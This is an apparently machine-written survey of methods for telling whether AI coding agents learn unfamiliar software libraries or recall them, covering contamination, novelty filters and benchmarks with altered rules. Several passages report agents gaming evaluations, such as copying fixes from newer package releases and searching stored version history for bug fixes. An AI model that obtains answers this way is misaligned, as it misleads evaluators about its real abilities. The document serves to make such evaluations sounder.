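# Measuring whether AI agents learn unfamiliar software libraries or recall familiar ones

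## What counts as learning a library, and why a passing test does not show it

A software library is reusable code that other programs call to do jobs such as drawing charts, reading spreadsheets or taking payments. A program uses a library through its application programming interface (API), a set of functions, types and rules. To draw a bar chart, a programmer has to know which function draws one, what data it accepts and what has to be done before calling it, but usually does not need to know how the code inside works.

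Libraries also offer abstractions, which are concepts with rules that hold across many uses. Learning a library means learning these rules well enough to handle cases nobody has shown you. For example, a calendar library might offer the "business day", with a rule about weekends and public holidays. Someone who has only seen a few examples may get a delivery date wrong when a holiday falls on a Friday, but someone who knows the rule can work out dates that appear in no manual.

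Programming is increasingly done by AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as an editor and a shell (a program that runs typed commands). The software that gives an agent these tools is called the harness. A model's numerical weights are fixed after training, and what they retain about subjects such as Python or web design is the model's parametric knowledge. A model can also learn from material supplied during use, such as a manual placed in its input, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning.

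The harness can greatly affect an agent's score. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another, according to an October 2026 news report by EconoTimes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for the older GPT-5.6 Sol after a change that let the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines each agent that uses a library as a combination of a model, a harness and settings. An evaluation measures that combination, so "the model learned the library" is shorthand for a claim about all three.

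### Five routes to a passing test

Evaluators usually grade a coding agent by running its program and comparing the output with the right answer. An agent can arrive at a passing program in at least five different ways.

An agent can pass a test by recalling a library that was in its training data. In *ReproBAIT* (2026), agents rebuilt biological AI tools from published papers, in some runs from the abstract alone. A second model then searched the transcripts of 72 attempts for details that were not in the supplied material. It flagged 7 attempts as clear recall and 17 more as suggestive of it. Of these 24 attempts, 17 involved the same tool. Flags were slightly more common when the agent had the full paper, so some may mark details that the agent had read there. Matching text is also weak evidence of recall, since a model can sometimes predict a string from its context without having memorised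 it. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the two with a measure that takes context into account.

Analogy is a looser use of parametric knowledge, in which an agent that has never seen a library guesses that it works like a similar one it has seen. The guess is often good because library designers copy each other. An agent's expectations also affect what it reads. Orlanski and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna, working with well-known libraries, searched their files for function names it already expected and didn't use the capabilities it did not recall.

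An agent may also bypass the library feature under test by writing ordinary code instead. This happens often enough to need its own measurement.

An agent may also find a ready answer, such as a finished solution on the web, a file of expected outputs left in the working folder, or an example in the manual that matches the task. Orlanski and colleagues prevented much of this by cutting off internet access and blocking attempts to install an existing human-written library as a substitute.

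An agent learns a library when it works out the library's rules from the manual, the source code, the examples or its own trial runs, and applies them to the task. In real runs, agents mix learning with recall and guessing. An agent can recall half of a library, look up a quarter and guess the rest.

### Merging two price lists

For example, an invented library for shopkeepers might have a "merge" operation that joins two price lists and keeps the lower price for each item. An item on only one list keeps its price. The task is to write a program that combines two lists by the library's merge rule. The lists are {tea 4, milk 2} and {tea 3, milk 5}, so the right answer is {tea 3, milk 2}.

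Python, the programming language most of these agents know best, has a built-in operation called "update" that joins two such lists, which Python calls dictionaries. If an item is in both, the value from the second list replaces the value from the first. An agent that assumes "merge" means the same thing will write an update and get {tea 3, milk 5}, where the price of milk shows that it made this assumption.

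| Route | What the agent does | Result | Output test | What would expose the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Writes a call retained from training (only possible if the library has leaked) | tea 3, milk 2 | Pass | The agent succeeds without the manual |
| Analogy | Treats merge as Python's update | tea 3, milk 5 | Fail | The output itself |
| Bypass | Writes a loop that keeps the lower price of each item | tea 3, milk 2 | Pass | The program never calls merge |
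| Ready answer | Copies the expected result from a test file | tea 3, milk 2 | Pass | New prices, or a log of the files opened |
| Learning | Reads the rule and calls merge | tea 3, milk 2 | Pass | The pass survives all of these checks |

The output test separates only one route from the other four, and whether it does so depends on the numbers. If the lists had been {tea 4, milk 5} and {tea 3, milk 2}, the later price would have been the lower one for both items, and update would have passed. A different analogy passes even with the original numbers. Python's Counter, a type for tallying things, has an operation that keeps the smaller of two counts, and it also gives {tea 3, milk 2}. That operation drops any item that appears in only one list, so adding sugar to the first list alone would make it fail the test.

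In a subtler failure, the agent misunderstands an operation but still writes a correct program. Suppose it believes that merge overwrites old prices, but calls the library's merge because the task uses the word. The program passes. The misunderstanding shows only when the agent has to choose between operations. If it is given the same two lists and told that the second contains corrections to the first, the right answer is now {tea 3, milk 5}, but the agent will call merge and print {tea 3, milk 2}.

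Output tests have the same problem in full-scale published experiments. Orlanski and colleagues gave agents programming problems with a human-written library, with libraries written by various AI models, and with no library. The mean share of tests passed was 86.4% with no library and between 84.1% and 86.6% with one. This near-tie is partly by design, because the problems had to be solvable without a library, but it means the pass rate gave almost no information about whether the library helped.

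*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) gives a cleaner demonstration. The researchers asked agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library, and ran 222 hidden tests against a demonstration page that used it. Two runs, by different agents, passed all 222. The researchers then disabled the library's code for resizing columns. In one run, 12 of the 29 resizing tests failed, as they should. In the other, all 29 still passed, because the page contained its own copy of the behaviour and never used the library. These agents were writing a library rather than learning someone else's, but a full score hid the difference between the two runs, just as it would in the price example.

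### Measuring how a skill is acquired

The general problem predates coding agents. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that one can learn little about a system from its skill at a task, because an experimenter can produce that skill with built-in knowledge or training data. His example is a lookup table that stores a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a suitable move, and answers a new situation with the move for the most similar stored one. With unlimited data the table can master any video game, but its ability to generalise does not improve, because that depends only on its measure of similarity.

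Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, accounting for its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the tasks differ from that experience. By this measure, if two systems have similar prior knowledge and similar practice on tasks not known in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. His formal version separates the learning system from the "skill program" it produces. During training, the system encounters situations, gets feedback and revises the program. The evaluation then freezes the program and scores it on new situations, and skill is the program's average score.

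The scheme fits coding agents almost literally. The code that an agent submits is a skill program, and the tests grade that code without examining how the agent, which is the system in this scheme, came to write it. The priors are the agent's parametric knowledge of the library and similar ones, and the experience is the manual, the examples and the trial runs. The difficulty is how far the tested cases differ from the cases shown.

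Critics have challenged the proposal as a definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's benchmarks may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Chollet himself disclaimed any "one true" definition. This barely affects the narrower use here, which relies only on the point that a score means little until one knows what the system started with and what it was given.

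Prior knowledge has been hard to keep out of even Chollet's own benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Models receive the grids as numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that Google's Gemini 3 named the right colours for those numbers in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. The foundation took this as a strong sign that ARC data was well represented in the model. The presence of test material, or close copies of it, in a model's training data is usually called contamination. The successor benchmark, also called ARC-AGI-3, uses new games and counts how many moves a solver needs the first time it plays each one. Frontier systems scored below 1% in March 2026. By December, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that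 GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%, though only with a special test setup.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Research on in-context learning has drawn a similar line inside the model. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish task recognition from task learning. Show a model several film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and it may simply recognise sentiment classification, which it knows from training. In that case the pairing of reviews with labels is irrelevant. With demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$ and a test input $x$, pure recognition means

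$$p(y \mid x, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}),$$

so that the model's answer depends on which inputs and which labels appear, and not on which goes with which. Task learning is the acquisition of a new mapping from the pairs themselves.

To separate recognizing a task from learning it, the researchers tested models on three versions of 16 classification datasets. The first kept the correct labels. The second assigned labels at random, so the model could rely only on recognition. The third replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols and removed all description of the task, so the model had to learn the mapping from the examples. The researchers reassigned the symbols at random for every prompt, because even "0" turned out to have a negative association. With random labels, accuracy stayed well above chance but hardly rose with larger models or more examples.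 With arbitrary symbols, accuracy rose with both, and the largest GPT-3 model needed only 16 examples to match its score with ordinary labels.

These are old models and simple tasks, but later work supports the distinction. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities compete during training. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traced them to different attention heads, the components of a model that move information between positions in the text. Removing the recognition heads made recognition collapse, while removing the learning heads mainly lowered accuracy.

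In the price example, a model that assumes merge works like Python's update is relying on recognition, while one that gets "keep the lower price" from the manual is learning. The experiments make this distinction look sharper than it is. Pan and colleagues concede that a model which seems to learn a new mapping may be matching it to some concept from training, which would make task learning an advanced form of recognition. "Keep the smaller number" is surely such a concept. No invented library will be entirely new, so evaluators can claim only that its particular combination of names, rules and exceptions was new.

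### What "truly learned" has to predict

Nobody can inspect an agent and see whether it has truly learned a library, so saying that it has is useful only if this implies predictions that could fail. A single correct output is a poor test of the claim. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to state the rule behind each answer to simple ARC-style puzzles. For a puzzle that asked for the colour in the middle of a row, Claude Sonnet 4 proposed to find the least frequent values, sort them by number and return the second smallest, which gave the right colour by luck. About 27% of the correct answers from OpenAI's o3 rested on unintended or wrong rules, compared with about 7% of people's, though some people's rules were too unclear to classify. A failed test does not prove that nothing was learned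 either, because when the models saw the puzzles as images, they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid.

More demanding tests reveal more failures. In *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), even the best model solved all ten test inputs on fewer than 24% of tasks. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) had models use each rule in five ways: write it as a program, judge examples, make a new example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from output to input. Models succeeded at all five 25 to 52 percentage points less often than they solved the standard puzzle. Part of that drop is expected, since passing five tests is harder than passing one. But models also contradicted themselves. When a model wrote a correct program for a rule and then got another use of the rule wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time on the public tasks.

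For libraries, the predictions to test are these:

- The agent fails in a closed-book condition, with the task but no documentation or source code, and succeeds once it has them. Recall predicts success both times.
- Its answers follow the rule when the rule changes. If the library and its manual now keep the higher price, the two lists give {tea 4, milk 5}. Memory of the old rule gives {tea 3, milk 2} and the Python habit gives {tea 3, milk 5}, so one input tells all three apart.
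- It handles cases and combinations that the material never showed, such as a merge of three lists followed by a discount.
- It needs only a modest amount of documentation and few trial runs, compared with what it needs for a familiar library of the same structure and difficulty.
- Its program calls the library, and breaks when somebody disables the feature.

*NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) already combines versions of two of these checks. It keeps a task for a given model only if the model fails it three times without information about the API, so novelty depends on the model as well as the library. It counts a solution as a pass only if the solution calls the function in question.

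The predictions can disagree when an agent reads the manual, understands the merge rule and then writes its own loop. The agent will follow every change to the rule, but the log will show no call to merge. It has learned the rule without using the library, so an evaluation should report the two findings separately instead of averaging them into one score.

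## Obtaining unfamiliar material and checking that it is unfamiliar

A closed-book run can show whether an agent is recalling a library, but later success with the manual counts as learning only if the library was new to the model. Unfamiliar libraries are hard to find because frontier models train on enormous amounts of public code, and their developers seldom publish a full list of it. An evaluator has to choose material that is probably new, then check that it is new to each model under test.

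### Recent, private and renamed libraries

The easiest way to obtain unfamiliar material is to use a library released after the model's training data ended. *When Language Model Meets Private Library* (Zan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used TorchData, a Python library for feeding data into machine-learning programs. The main model in the study, CodeGen, was trained on GitHub code from before October 2021. TorchData came out after that, and GitHub had no code that used it, so the researchers treated it as a private library. They studied its manual and wrote 50 problems by hand.

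This kind of novelty is temporary. TorchData has been public for more than four years, so the training data of a model trained since then may include its manual, its source code and the 50 problems, which are also on GitHub. A release date can also be later than the date the material became public. Many open-source projects are developed in public, so a new function can be online for months before the release that contains it.

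A company's internal library stays unfamiliar for longer, because it never appears on public sites. It also makes the test realistic, since programmers often write code with private libraries. But if the evaluator can't publish the library, nobody else can rerun the test or find mistakes in it. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the library to the company that runs the model.

Zan and colleagues avoided the secrecy problem by disguising public libraries. They took 101 problems for Pandas, the standard Python library for tables of data, and changed every keyword related to it. Pandas became "monkey", its central type, the dataframe, became "knowledgeframe", and the function "isin" became "iscontain". The result was MonkeyEval. They made BeatNumEval the same way from 101 problems for NumPy, a library for numerical work. They also paraphrased the manual by hand so that models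 would not have seen its text. OpenAI's Codex solved 18.88% of the original Pandas problems on the first attempt, but 1.47% of the disguised ones.

The drop shows that Codex could not guess the new names. The ideas behind them were still familiar, because a knowledgeframe has the same rows, columns and filters as a dataframe. A model that recognizes the renamed library as Pandas needs only a list of the new names and can take everything else from what it already knows. Renaming is a reasonable way to test whether a model picks up names from a manual, but a poor way to test whether it can learn an abstraction.

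In the same study, CodeGen without documentation solved 6.72% of the problems for TorchData, a new library, but only 0.95% of those in MonkeyEval, which uses a disguised old one. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different problems. TorchData was probably easier to guess because its designers chose conventional names such as "concat" and "cycle", while the Monkey names are arbitrary. Some success without documentation is therefore to be expected on a new library, and does not prove that the library was in the training data.

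### Altered APIs, rare languages and invented rules

Evaluators can also keep a real library's names and invent a change to one of its functions. *CodeUpdateArena* (2025) uses synthetic API updates of this kind to test methods of editing new knowledge into a model. For example, an evaluator might give a sorting function an invented option that puts missing values first, which no earlier manual would describe. However, the model still knows the rest of the library, so it has little to learn, and a sensible change with a sensible name is easy to guess.

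Obscure programming languages are another option, and EsoLang-Bench uses them to test whether models can learn by running code. But a model may have seen even a rare language in training. *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) points out that StarCoder2, an open code model, was trained on a collection covering 619 programming languages. A language with only a few hundred public programs may also have a complete manual online, and a model could learn the rules from that.

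Inventing a library from scratch gives the evaluator the most control. The evaluator knows every rule, can write variants of the library, and can decide when anyone else sees it. But inventing a library takes work, and the result may be artificial, since no working programmer has ever used it.

### CL-bench, a large collection of new knowledge

The most ambitious attempt to write new material by hand is CL-bench, which covers much more than software. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, built it to measure how well models learn new knowledge in context. It has 500 contexts, each a body of text to learn from, and 1,899 tasks. Experts spent an average of 20 hours on each context, or about 10,000 hours in total.

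The experts produced new knowledge in three ways:

- They invented it outright, for example by writing the laws and court precedents of a fictional country, or a programming language with its own syntax.
- They altered real material, such as historical events, mathematical definitions or technical specifications.
- They used niche or very recent material, such as new research findings and manuals for newly released products.

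About half of the tasks (51.1%) come in sequences where later tasks depend on the solutions to earlier ones. The inputs average 10,400 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and the longest has 65,000. The contexts fall into four groups: specialist knowledge, rule systems, procedures, and data or simulations from which the model must work out a pattern.

One software example is a manual for an imaginary fleet of delivery drones. A user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods and tells the model to skip the safety checks by calling a function that does not exist. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to call that function, but its alternative left out the airspace request that the manual requires and did not fill in which drone to use or where to send it. The model met two of the four requirements and failed the task.

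Most tasks have many more requirements. Experts wrote 31,607 in total, an average of 16.6 per task, each as a yes-or-no question about the answer. GPT-5.1 marks the answers, and an answer has to meet every requirement to count as a solution. Because GPT-5.1 was also one of the models under test, the researchers had two other models mark answers as well, and both agreed with it more than 90% of the time.

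In the first results, GPT-5.1 solved the most tasks, 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. The newer GPT-5.2 solved 18.1%, and the average over ten models was 17.2%. Scores depended heavily on the kind of material. Among the tasks on rule systems, GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of those on laws and regulations, while most models solved fewer than 15% of those on new mathematical formalisms. The average on data and simulations was 11.8%.

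These scores come from models of late 2025, so they are weak evidence of how today's best models perform. The research group Epoch AI also tracks CL-bench, using results from the public leaderboard and breaking them down by the four groups. A later model, MiniMax M3, scored 20.5%, according to a June 2026 listing, LLM Stats' *CL-bench*. That listing covers only one model, so it does not show how much the best models have improved.

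### Is the CL-bench material really new?

Dou and colleagues checked whether the tasks depend on the supplied text by running 1,000 of them again without it. The model solved 0.9%. Because of the marking scheme, this low score is weaker evidence that the knowledge was new than it appears.

Suppose a model could meet each requirement from memory with a probability of 75%. On a task with 17 independent requirements, its chance of meeting all of them would be

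$$0.75^{17} \approx 0.008,$$

or 0.8%. Real requirements overlap, so the true figure would be higher, but a model could clearly know a good deal about a subject and still score close to zero. Some requirements do concern public facts. One that the researchers quote asks for the production budget of a *Star Wars* film. The share of individual requirements that a model meets without the context would be a much better measure of what it already knew.

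A low score without the context is also useless if the context does not contain the answer. CL-bench does well on this point. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the individual items in its task specifications to the task or context, mostly to explicit statements. Another 0.4% were impossible to derive, and the remaining 4.1% came with too little text to judge. The same study tested twelve methods of helping models use the material and found only limited gains over supplying the full text.

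Tencent Hunyuan's *CL-bench* page offers the tasks and their marking requirements in a single downloadable file, so a developer who collects that file for training also collects a description of every correct answer. Tencent tested one of its own models, HY 2.0, but Dou and colleagues note that they finished the data after that model was released, which rules out a leak. As with any public test, a leak could still affect the scores of models trained after the benchmark came out.

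### Checking novelty for each model

Novelty depends on the model, so evaluators have to repeat the check for each one. The most detailed procedure for this is the one Liu and colleagues used to build NovelAPIBench. It starts with 21 Python libraries and a date, 1 December 2023.

For each library, a program installs the last release before that date and a recent one, then compares their public functions, methods and classes. An item counts as new if it has no counterpart in the old release, and as modified if its parameters have changed. For example, one function in an image-generation library gained a third input that sets the type of the output. The program discards items that are private, deprecated or barely documented. Two libraries had no release before that date, so all their public functions were candidates.

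This produced 2,600 candidates. The researchers could assemble full documentation for 1,893 of them, and a language model then wrote programming tasks based on those. Each task is a program with a gap to fill, and its description never names the function under test. After the researchers checked the reference solutions by running them, 2,329 tasks remained.

The novelty filter then keeps only the tasks that the model fails in all three attempts without documentation, with some randomness to make the attempts differ. Finally, a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, must solve each task at least once in three attempts with the full documentation, because a task it can't solve even then may be broken.

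The main model in the study, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, solved only 8% of the 2,329 tasks at least once in three attempts, and the larger 14B version solved 10%. For the 7B model, the novelty filter removed the solved tasks, leaving 2,145, and the solvability check and a few technical exclusions then reduced the total to 1,670. Both models are small and fairly old, and a current frontier model's training data might well include many functions released soon after December 2023. Liu and colleagues designed the procedure so that others can rerun it with a later date.

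Each model ends up with its own set of tasks, which makes scores hard to compare. A stronger model's set keeps fewer of the easy tasks, so it is harder overall. The researchers therefore compared models only on the 1,405 tasks that remained in all six models' sets.

### How filtering on failure distorts the score

Keeping only the tasks that a model failed pushes its closed-book score towards zero, whatever the model knows. The evaluator has removed every task the model passed, so the score on the attempts used for filtering is exactly zero, even though some of the failures were bad luck.

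Let $p_i$ be the model's chance of solving task $i$ in one closed-book attempt. The task survives three independent attempts with probability $(1-p_i)^3$. On a fresh attempt after the filter, the expected score is roughly

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^3}{\sum_i (1-p_i)^3}.$$

In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 tasks, the model cannot solve 600, solves each of another 300 one time in five, and is familiar enough with the last 100 to solve each four times in five.

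| Chance of solving a task | Tasks before the filter | Expected to survive | Expected to pass a fresh attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| 20% | 300 | 154 | 31 |
| 80% | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| All tasks | 1,000 | 754 | 31 |

(The columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The model would score 14% before the filter. It scores zero on the surviving tasks in the filtering attempts, but about 4% on a fresh attempt. If it then solves half of these tasks with the manual, the manual has raised its score by 46 percentage points, not 50. The filter is good at removing tasks that the model knows but bad at removing those it only sometimes gets right.

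The distortion can be much worse. If every task in the pool had a 20% chance of success, the filter would remove about half of them by chance. The remaining tasks would be no newer to the model than the removed ones, and the model would score 20% again on a fresh run. Three failures on a single task are weak evidence, since a model that succeeds 60% of the time will still fail three times in a row about 6% of the time.

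The evaluator can correct for this with little extra work by running the closed-book condition again after choosing the tasks and reporting only the new result. NovelAPIBench includes such a run. On 348 of the selected tasks, the unmodified Qwen model solved one (0.3%) without documentation. The selection effect was small there because the model had rarely succeeded in the first place. It would matter more for a strong model that can often guess.

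The solvability check, by contrast, probably raises other models' scores with the manual, because it removes tasks that GPT-5-mini fails with the manual. Removing broken tasks is sensible, but the check can't distinguish them from tasks that are too hard for GPT-5-mini, so it removes both. Evaluators should therefore also publish scores on the unfiltered tasks, or have a person inspect the tasks that GPT-5-mini failed.

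### A failure does not prove that the material is new

A model can fail a closed-book task on a library it has seen many times. Maveli and colleagues tested 15 models on classic algorithms, such as finding the shortest route through a network. They chose algorithms so widely published that the models had almost certainly seen them all in training, yet the models passed only 41.2% of the problems. For the same model and algorithm, the pass rate could fall by more than 10 percentage points when the network was given as a grid of numbers instead of a list of connections. A novelty filter based only on failure would have labelled much of this familiar material as new.

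NovelAPIBench has an extra source of false alarms because its task descriptions don't name the function that a solution has to call. One task asks for a filter that removes high frequencies from audio, and the expected answer uses a function in an image-generation library. A competent programmer might write the filter by hand or use a better-known library, and either would count as a failure. In the main model's closed-book runs, 83.1% of the tasks failed because the model used something other than the intended function or called nothing suitable. Some of these failures surely reflect ignorance of the function, but others may only reflect a different choice.

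Liu and colleagues also counted how many of each model's surviving tasks involved functions newer than the model. For Seed-Coder-8B, released in June 2025, the figure was only 48.2%. The rest involved functions that were already public when the model was released, yet it still failed on them. The study's main findings held when the researchers kept only the newer functions. But a model's failure without the manual does not show that it has never seen a function, which requires separate evidence.

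In a second closed-book question, the evaluator can name the function and ask the model what arguments it takes, what it returns and how it treats an unusual input. A correct answer shows that the model could already recall the function, even though it did not use it. Prior knowledge is less likely with an invented library, but the question is still useful for detecting a leak.

### Looking for memorised solutions

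Evaluators also look for direct evidence that a model was trained on the test material. If the training data is public, they can search it for the solutions. Maveli and colleagues cite earlier work that found between 3.6% and 20.8% of the reference solutions in coding benchmarks almost word for word in common training collections. It also found that models do significantly better on problems whose solutions resemble something in their training data.

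Searching for matching text detects only one kind of memory. Maveli and colleagues distinguish recitation, where a model reproduces a stored string, from retrieval, where it rebuilds a known solution in a form it may never have seen, and from synthesis, where it works out something new. A model that has learned a library's rules can write original code with it, and no text search will trace that code to a source. Most frontier developers also keep their training data private, so outsiders have to test the model instead.

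The best-known case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects that was long the standard test of coding agents. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the text of a bug report and asked which file contained the bug. The models could not see the project's files, so they had to rely on memory or on hints in the report. The best result was 76% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with at most 53% on projects outside the benchmark. The second figure suggests that bug reports often reveal the location. The gap between the two suggests that models may remember the benchmark's tasks, but it could also come from familiarity with the famous projects the tasks are drawn from.

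In February 2026, OpenAI said it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It had found that some tests rejected correct solutions and that leading models, including those of its competitors, could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. Reproducing a specific fix is stronger evidence of memorization than naming a file, but it doesn't show how much of a model's score depended on memory, because a model that remembers a fix may also be able to work it out.

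For a library evaluation, the equivalent probe is to give the model the first half of a reference solution or a page of the manual and ask it to continue. An exact continuation that includes arbitrary details, such as an invented error code, is strong evidence of a leak, while a merely sensible continuation is weak evidence. Planting a few details that nobody could guess in an invented library therefore makes a leak easier to detect.

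### Answers that the agent can reach

An agent may be able to use its tools to look up a library that its model has not learned. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* reports consistent cheating on Senior SWE-bench, which tests agents on the work of senior engineers. For example, agents copied fixes from newer releases on PyPI and npm, the public registries for Python and JavaScript packages. Snorkel AI removed five tasks from the score.

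A project's history can also contain the answer. Programmers usually keep code in a version-control system, which stores every past change. If an evaluator rewinds a project to just before a bug fix but leaves the later changes in storage, an agent can look up the fix. In September 2025, a report posted on SWE-bench's public issue tracker showed agents doing this on SWE-bench Verified, by searching the stored history for the bug and finding the change that fixed it.

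Cutting off the network stops the downloads but not the search through stored history, so the evaluator also has to delete the later history, cached packages and any newer copy of the library on the machine. In the closed-book condition, an agent could also read the source code and built-in help that usually come with an installed Python library. NovelAPIBench avoids this problem because its models write a single piece of code instead of exploring as agents. When testing an agent, the evaluator can leave the library out of the closed-book environment and run the finished code somewhere else.

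### Keeping a test new

A rolling benchmark replaces old tasks with new ones as training cutoffs advance. LiveCodeBench, for example, tests a model on programming problems published after its training cutoff. This limits contamination but makes progress hard to track, because the newest problems may be easier or harder than last year's. An evaluator can check for this by running the same older model on each new batch. If its score jumps, the new batch is probably easier.

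Private test questions stay usable for longer. The hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems, includes problems that its owners have not published. The Aggregate Digest lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 82.93% on 41 of these. That is 34 correct answers, so each problem is worth more than two percentage points. Private sets tend to be small because a trusted expert has to write every question and one leak can make it unusable. For libraries, a generator that writes new rules and matching tests from a private recipe would give many more questions, as long as the recipe stays secret.

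The idea under test can become public while the test stays the same. In October 2026, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which did not know the human method, achieved 15% and 2% of its improvement. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so for them the task was partly a test of whether they could rebuild something they had read about.

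The newer models' higher scores therefore don't show that they are better at research. Some of the improvement may be real, since these models may also be more capable, and knowing about the method did not let them solve the task completely. Separating the two effects would require a second method that none of the four models had seen. The same problem arises in library evaluations whenever a new model comes out. The evaluator has to repeat the closed-book check on that model and, if it passes, compare it with the older ones on material that none of them has seen.

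## Changing what familiar names and symbols mean

An evaluator can test whether an agent learns from documentation by changing what familiar material means. Suppose a manual defines the plus sign as subtraction, and a program computes 10 + 3. An agent gets 7 if it follows the manual and 13 if it uses the usual meaning. Because recall leads to the wrong answer, the evaluator doesn't have to prove that the model has never seen the material.

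As with the price lists, the choice of numbers matters, because 10 + 0 gives 10 whether the plus sign means add or subtract. A real Python library could make the plus sign subtract, because Python lets libraries define what the sign does to their own objects.

### An early test with swapped Python functions

In 2023, language models almost completely failed a test that changed what familiar names mean. In Python, the built-in function `len` returns the length of a list, and `print` displays something on the screen. After the line `len, print = print, len` swaps the two names, a program has to use `len(print(x))` to display the length of x.

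In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) took 1,000 functions from public GitHub projects and put a line before each one that swapped two built-in functions the code used. They then compared the probability each model gave to the original code, which was now wrong, with the probability it gave to a corrected version. Every model gave the wrong code a higher probability every time. Guessing would have been right half the time, so a score of zero suggests a strong bias toward the functions' usual meanings rather than confusion. In the OPT and GPT-3 families, the bias toward the wrong code was stronger in larger models.

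The researchers also showed chat models both versions and asked them to pick the correct one. Anthropic's models picked it 10% to 18% of the time, and OpenAI's less than 4%. A similar task in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit. Small models did better than chance, but in over half of the model families the largest model scored at or below chance.

In the Python experiment, the models may have preferred the wrong continuation partly because it looked more normal. It was real code from popular projects, which the models may have seen word for word, while the corrected version was odd-looking text that nobody had written. A better test makes the model work out an answer, so that the evaluator can check whether the answer fits the new meaning.

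### A small language with altered rules

PLSemanticsBench does this with short computer programs. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote these programs in a tiny version of the programming language C, with whole-number variables, arithmetic, comparisons, if-else choices and loops, but no functions or libraries. One program adds up the even numbers from 3 to 8 and should end with a sum of 18.

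The prompt contains the program, a complete set of formal rules for the language, and an instruction to use only those rules. The model must give the final value of every variable, and a single wrong value makes the whole answer wrong.

The researchers wrote the rules in two styles. The small-step rules divide a program's execution into tiny actions, so an addition needs one rule for working out the left side, one for the right side and one for adding the results. The K rules, named after a framework for defining programming languages, handle the addition in a single rule. There are 78 small-step rules and 36 K rules. In simplified form, the small-step rule for adding two values is

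$$\frac{v_3 = v_1 + v_2}{\langle v_1 + v_2,\ \sigma \rangle \rightarrow v_3}$$

The bottom line means that when the program contains $v_1 + v_2$, the result $v_3$ replaces it. The top line defines that result, and $\sigma$ stands for the current values of the variables.

In the swap condition, familiar operators trade meanings. Plus trades with minus, multiplication with division, "less than" with "greater than", "equal" with "not equal", and "and" with "or". The rule for the plus sign becomes

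$$\frac{v_3 = v_1 - v_2}{\langle v_1 + v_2,\ \sigma \rangle \rightarrow v_3}$$

The new-symbol condition replaces the operators and keywords such as "while" with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, a rarely used alphabet. The model can learn what a letter means only from the rules.

A model might fail simply because it can't read this notation, so the researchers first tested whether models could match formal rules to plain-English descriptions, choosing from five options each time. Most models were nearly perfect, even with the altered rules.

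### Two measures and what they miss

The main test used 162 short programs, with a median length of 19 lines, that the researchers had adapted by hand from coding problems. They tested 11 models and defined two measures. If $A$ is the percentage of programs that a model gets right, then

$$\text{effect of supplying the rules} = A_{\text{standard}} - A_{\text{no rules}}$$

$$\text{effect of altering the rules} = A_{\text{altered}} - A_{\text{standard}}$$

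The table shows the scores of four models on the short programs.

| Model | Style of rules | No rules | Standard rules | Swapped | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | K | 100% | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| QwQ 32B | K | 93% | 98% | 71% | 82% |
| QwQ 32B | Small-step | 93% | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | K | 93% | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Small-step | 93% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
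| GPT-4o-mini | Small-step | 31% | 24% | 6% | 8% |

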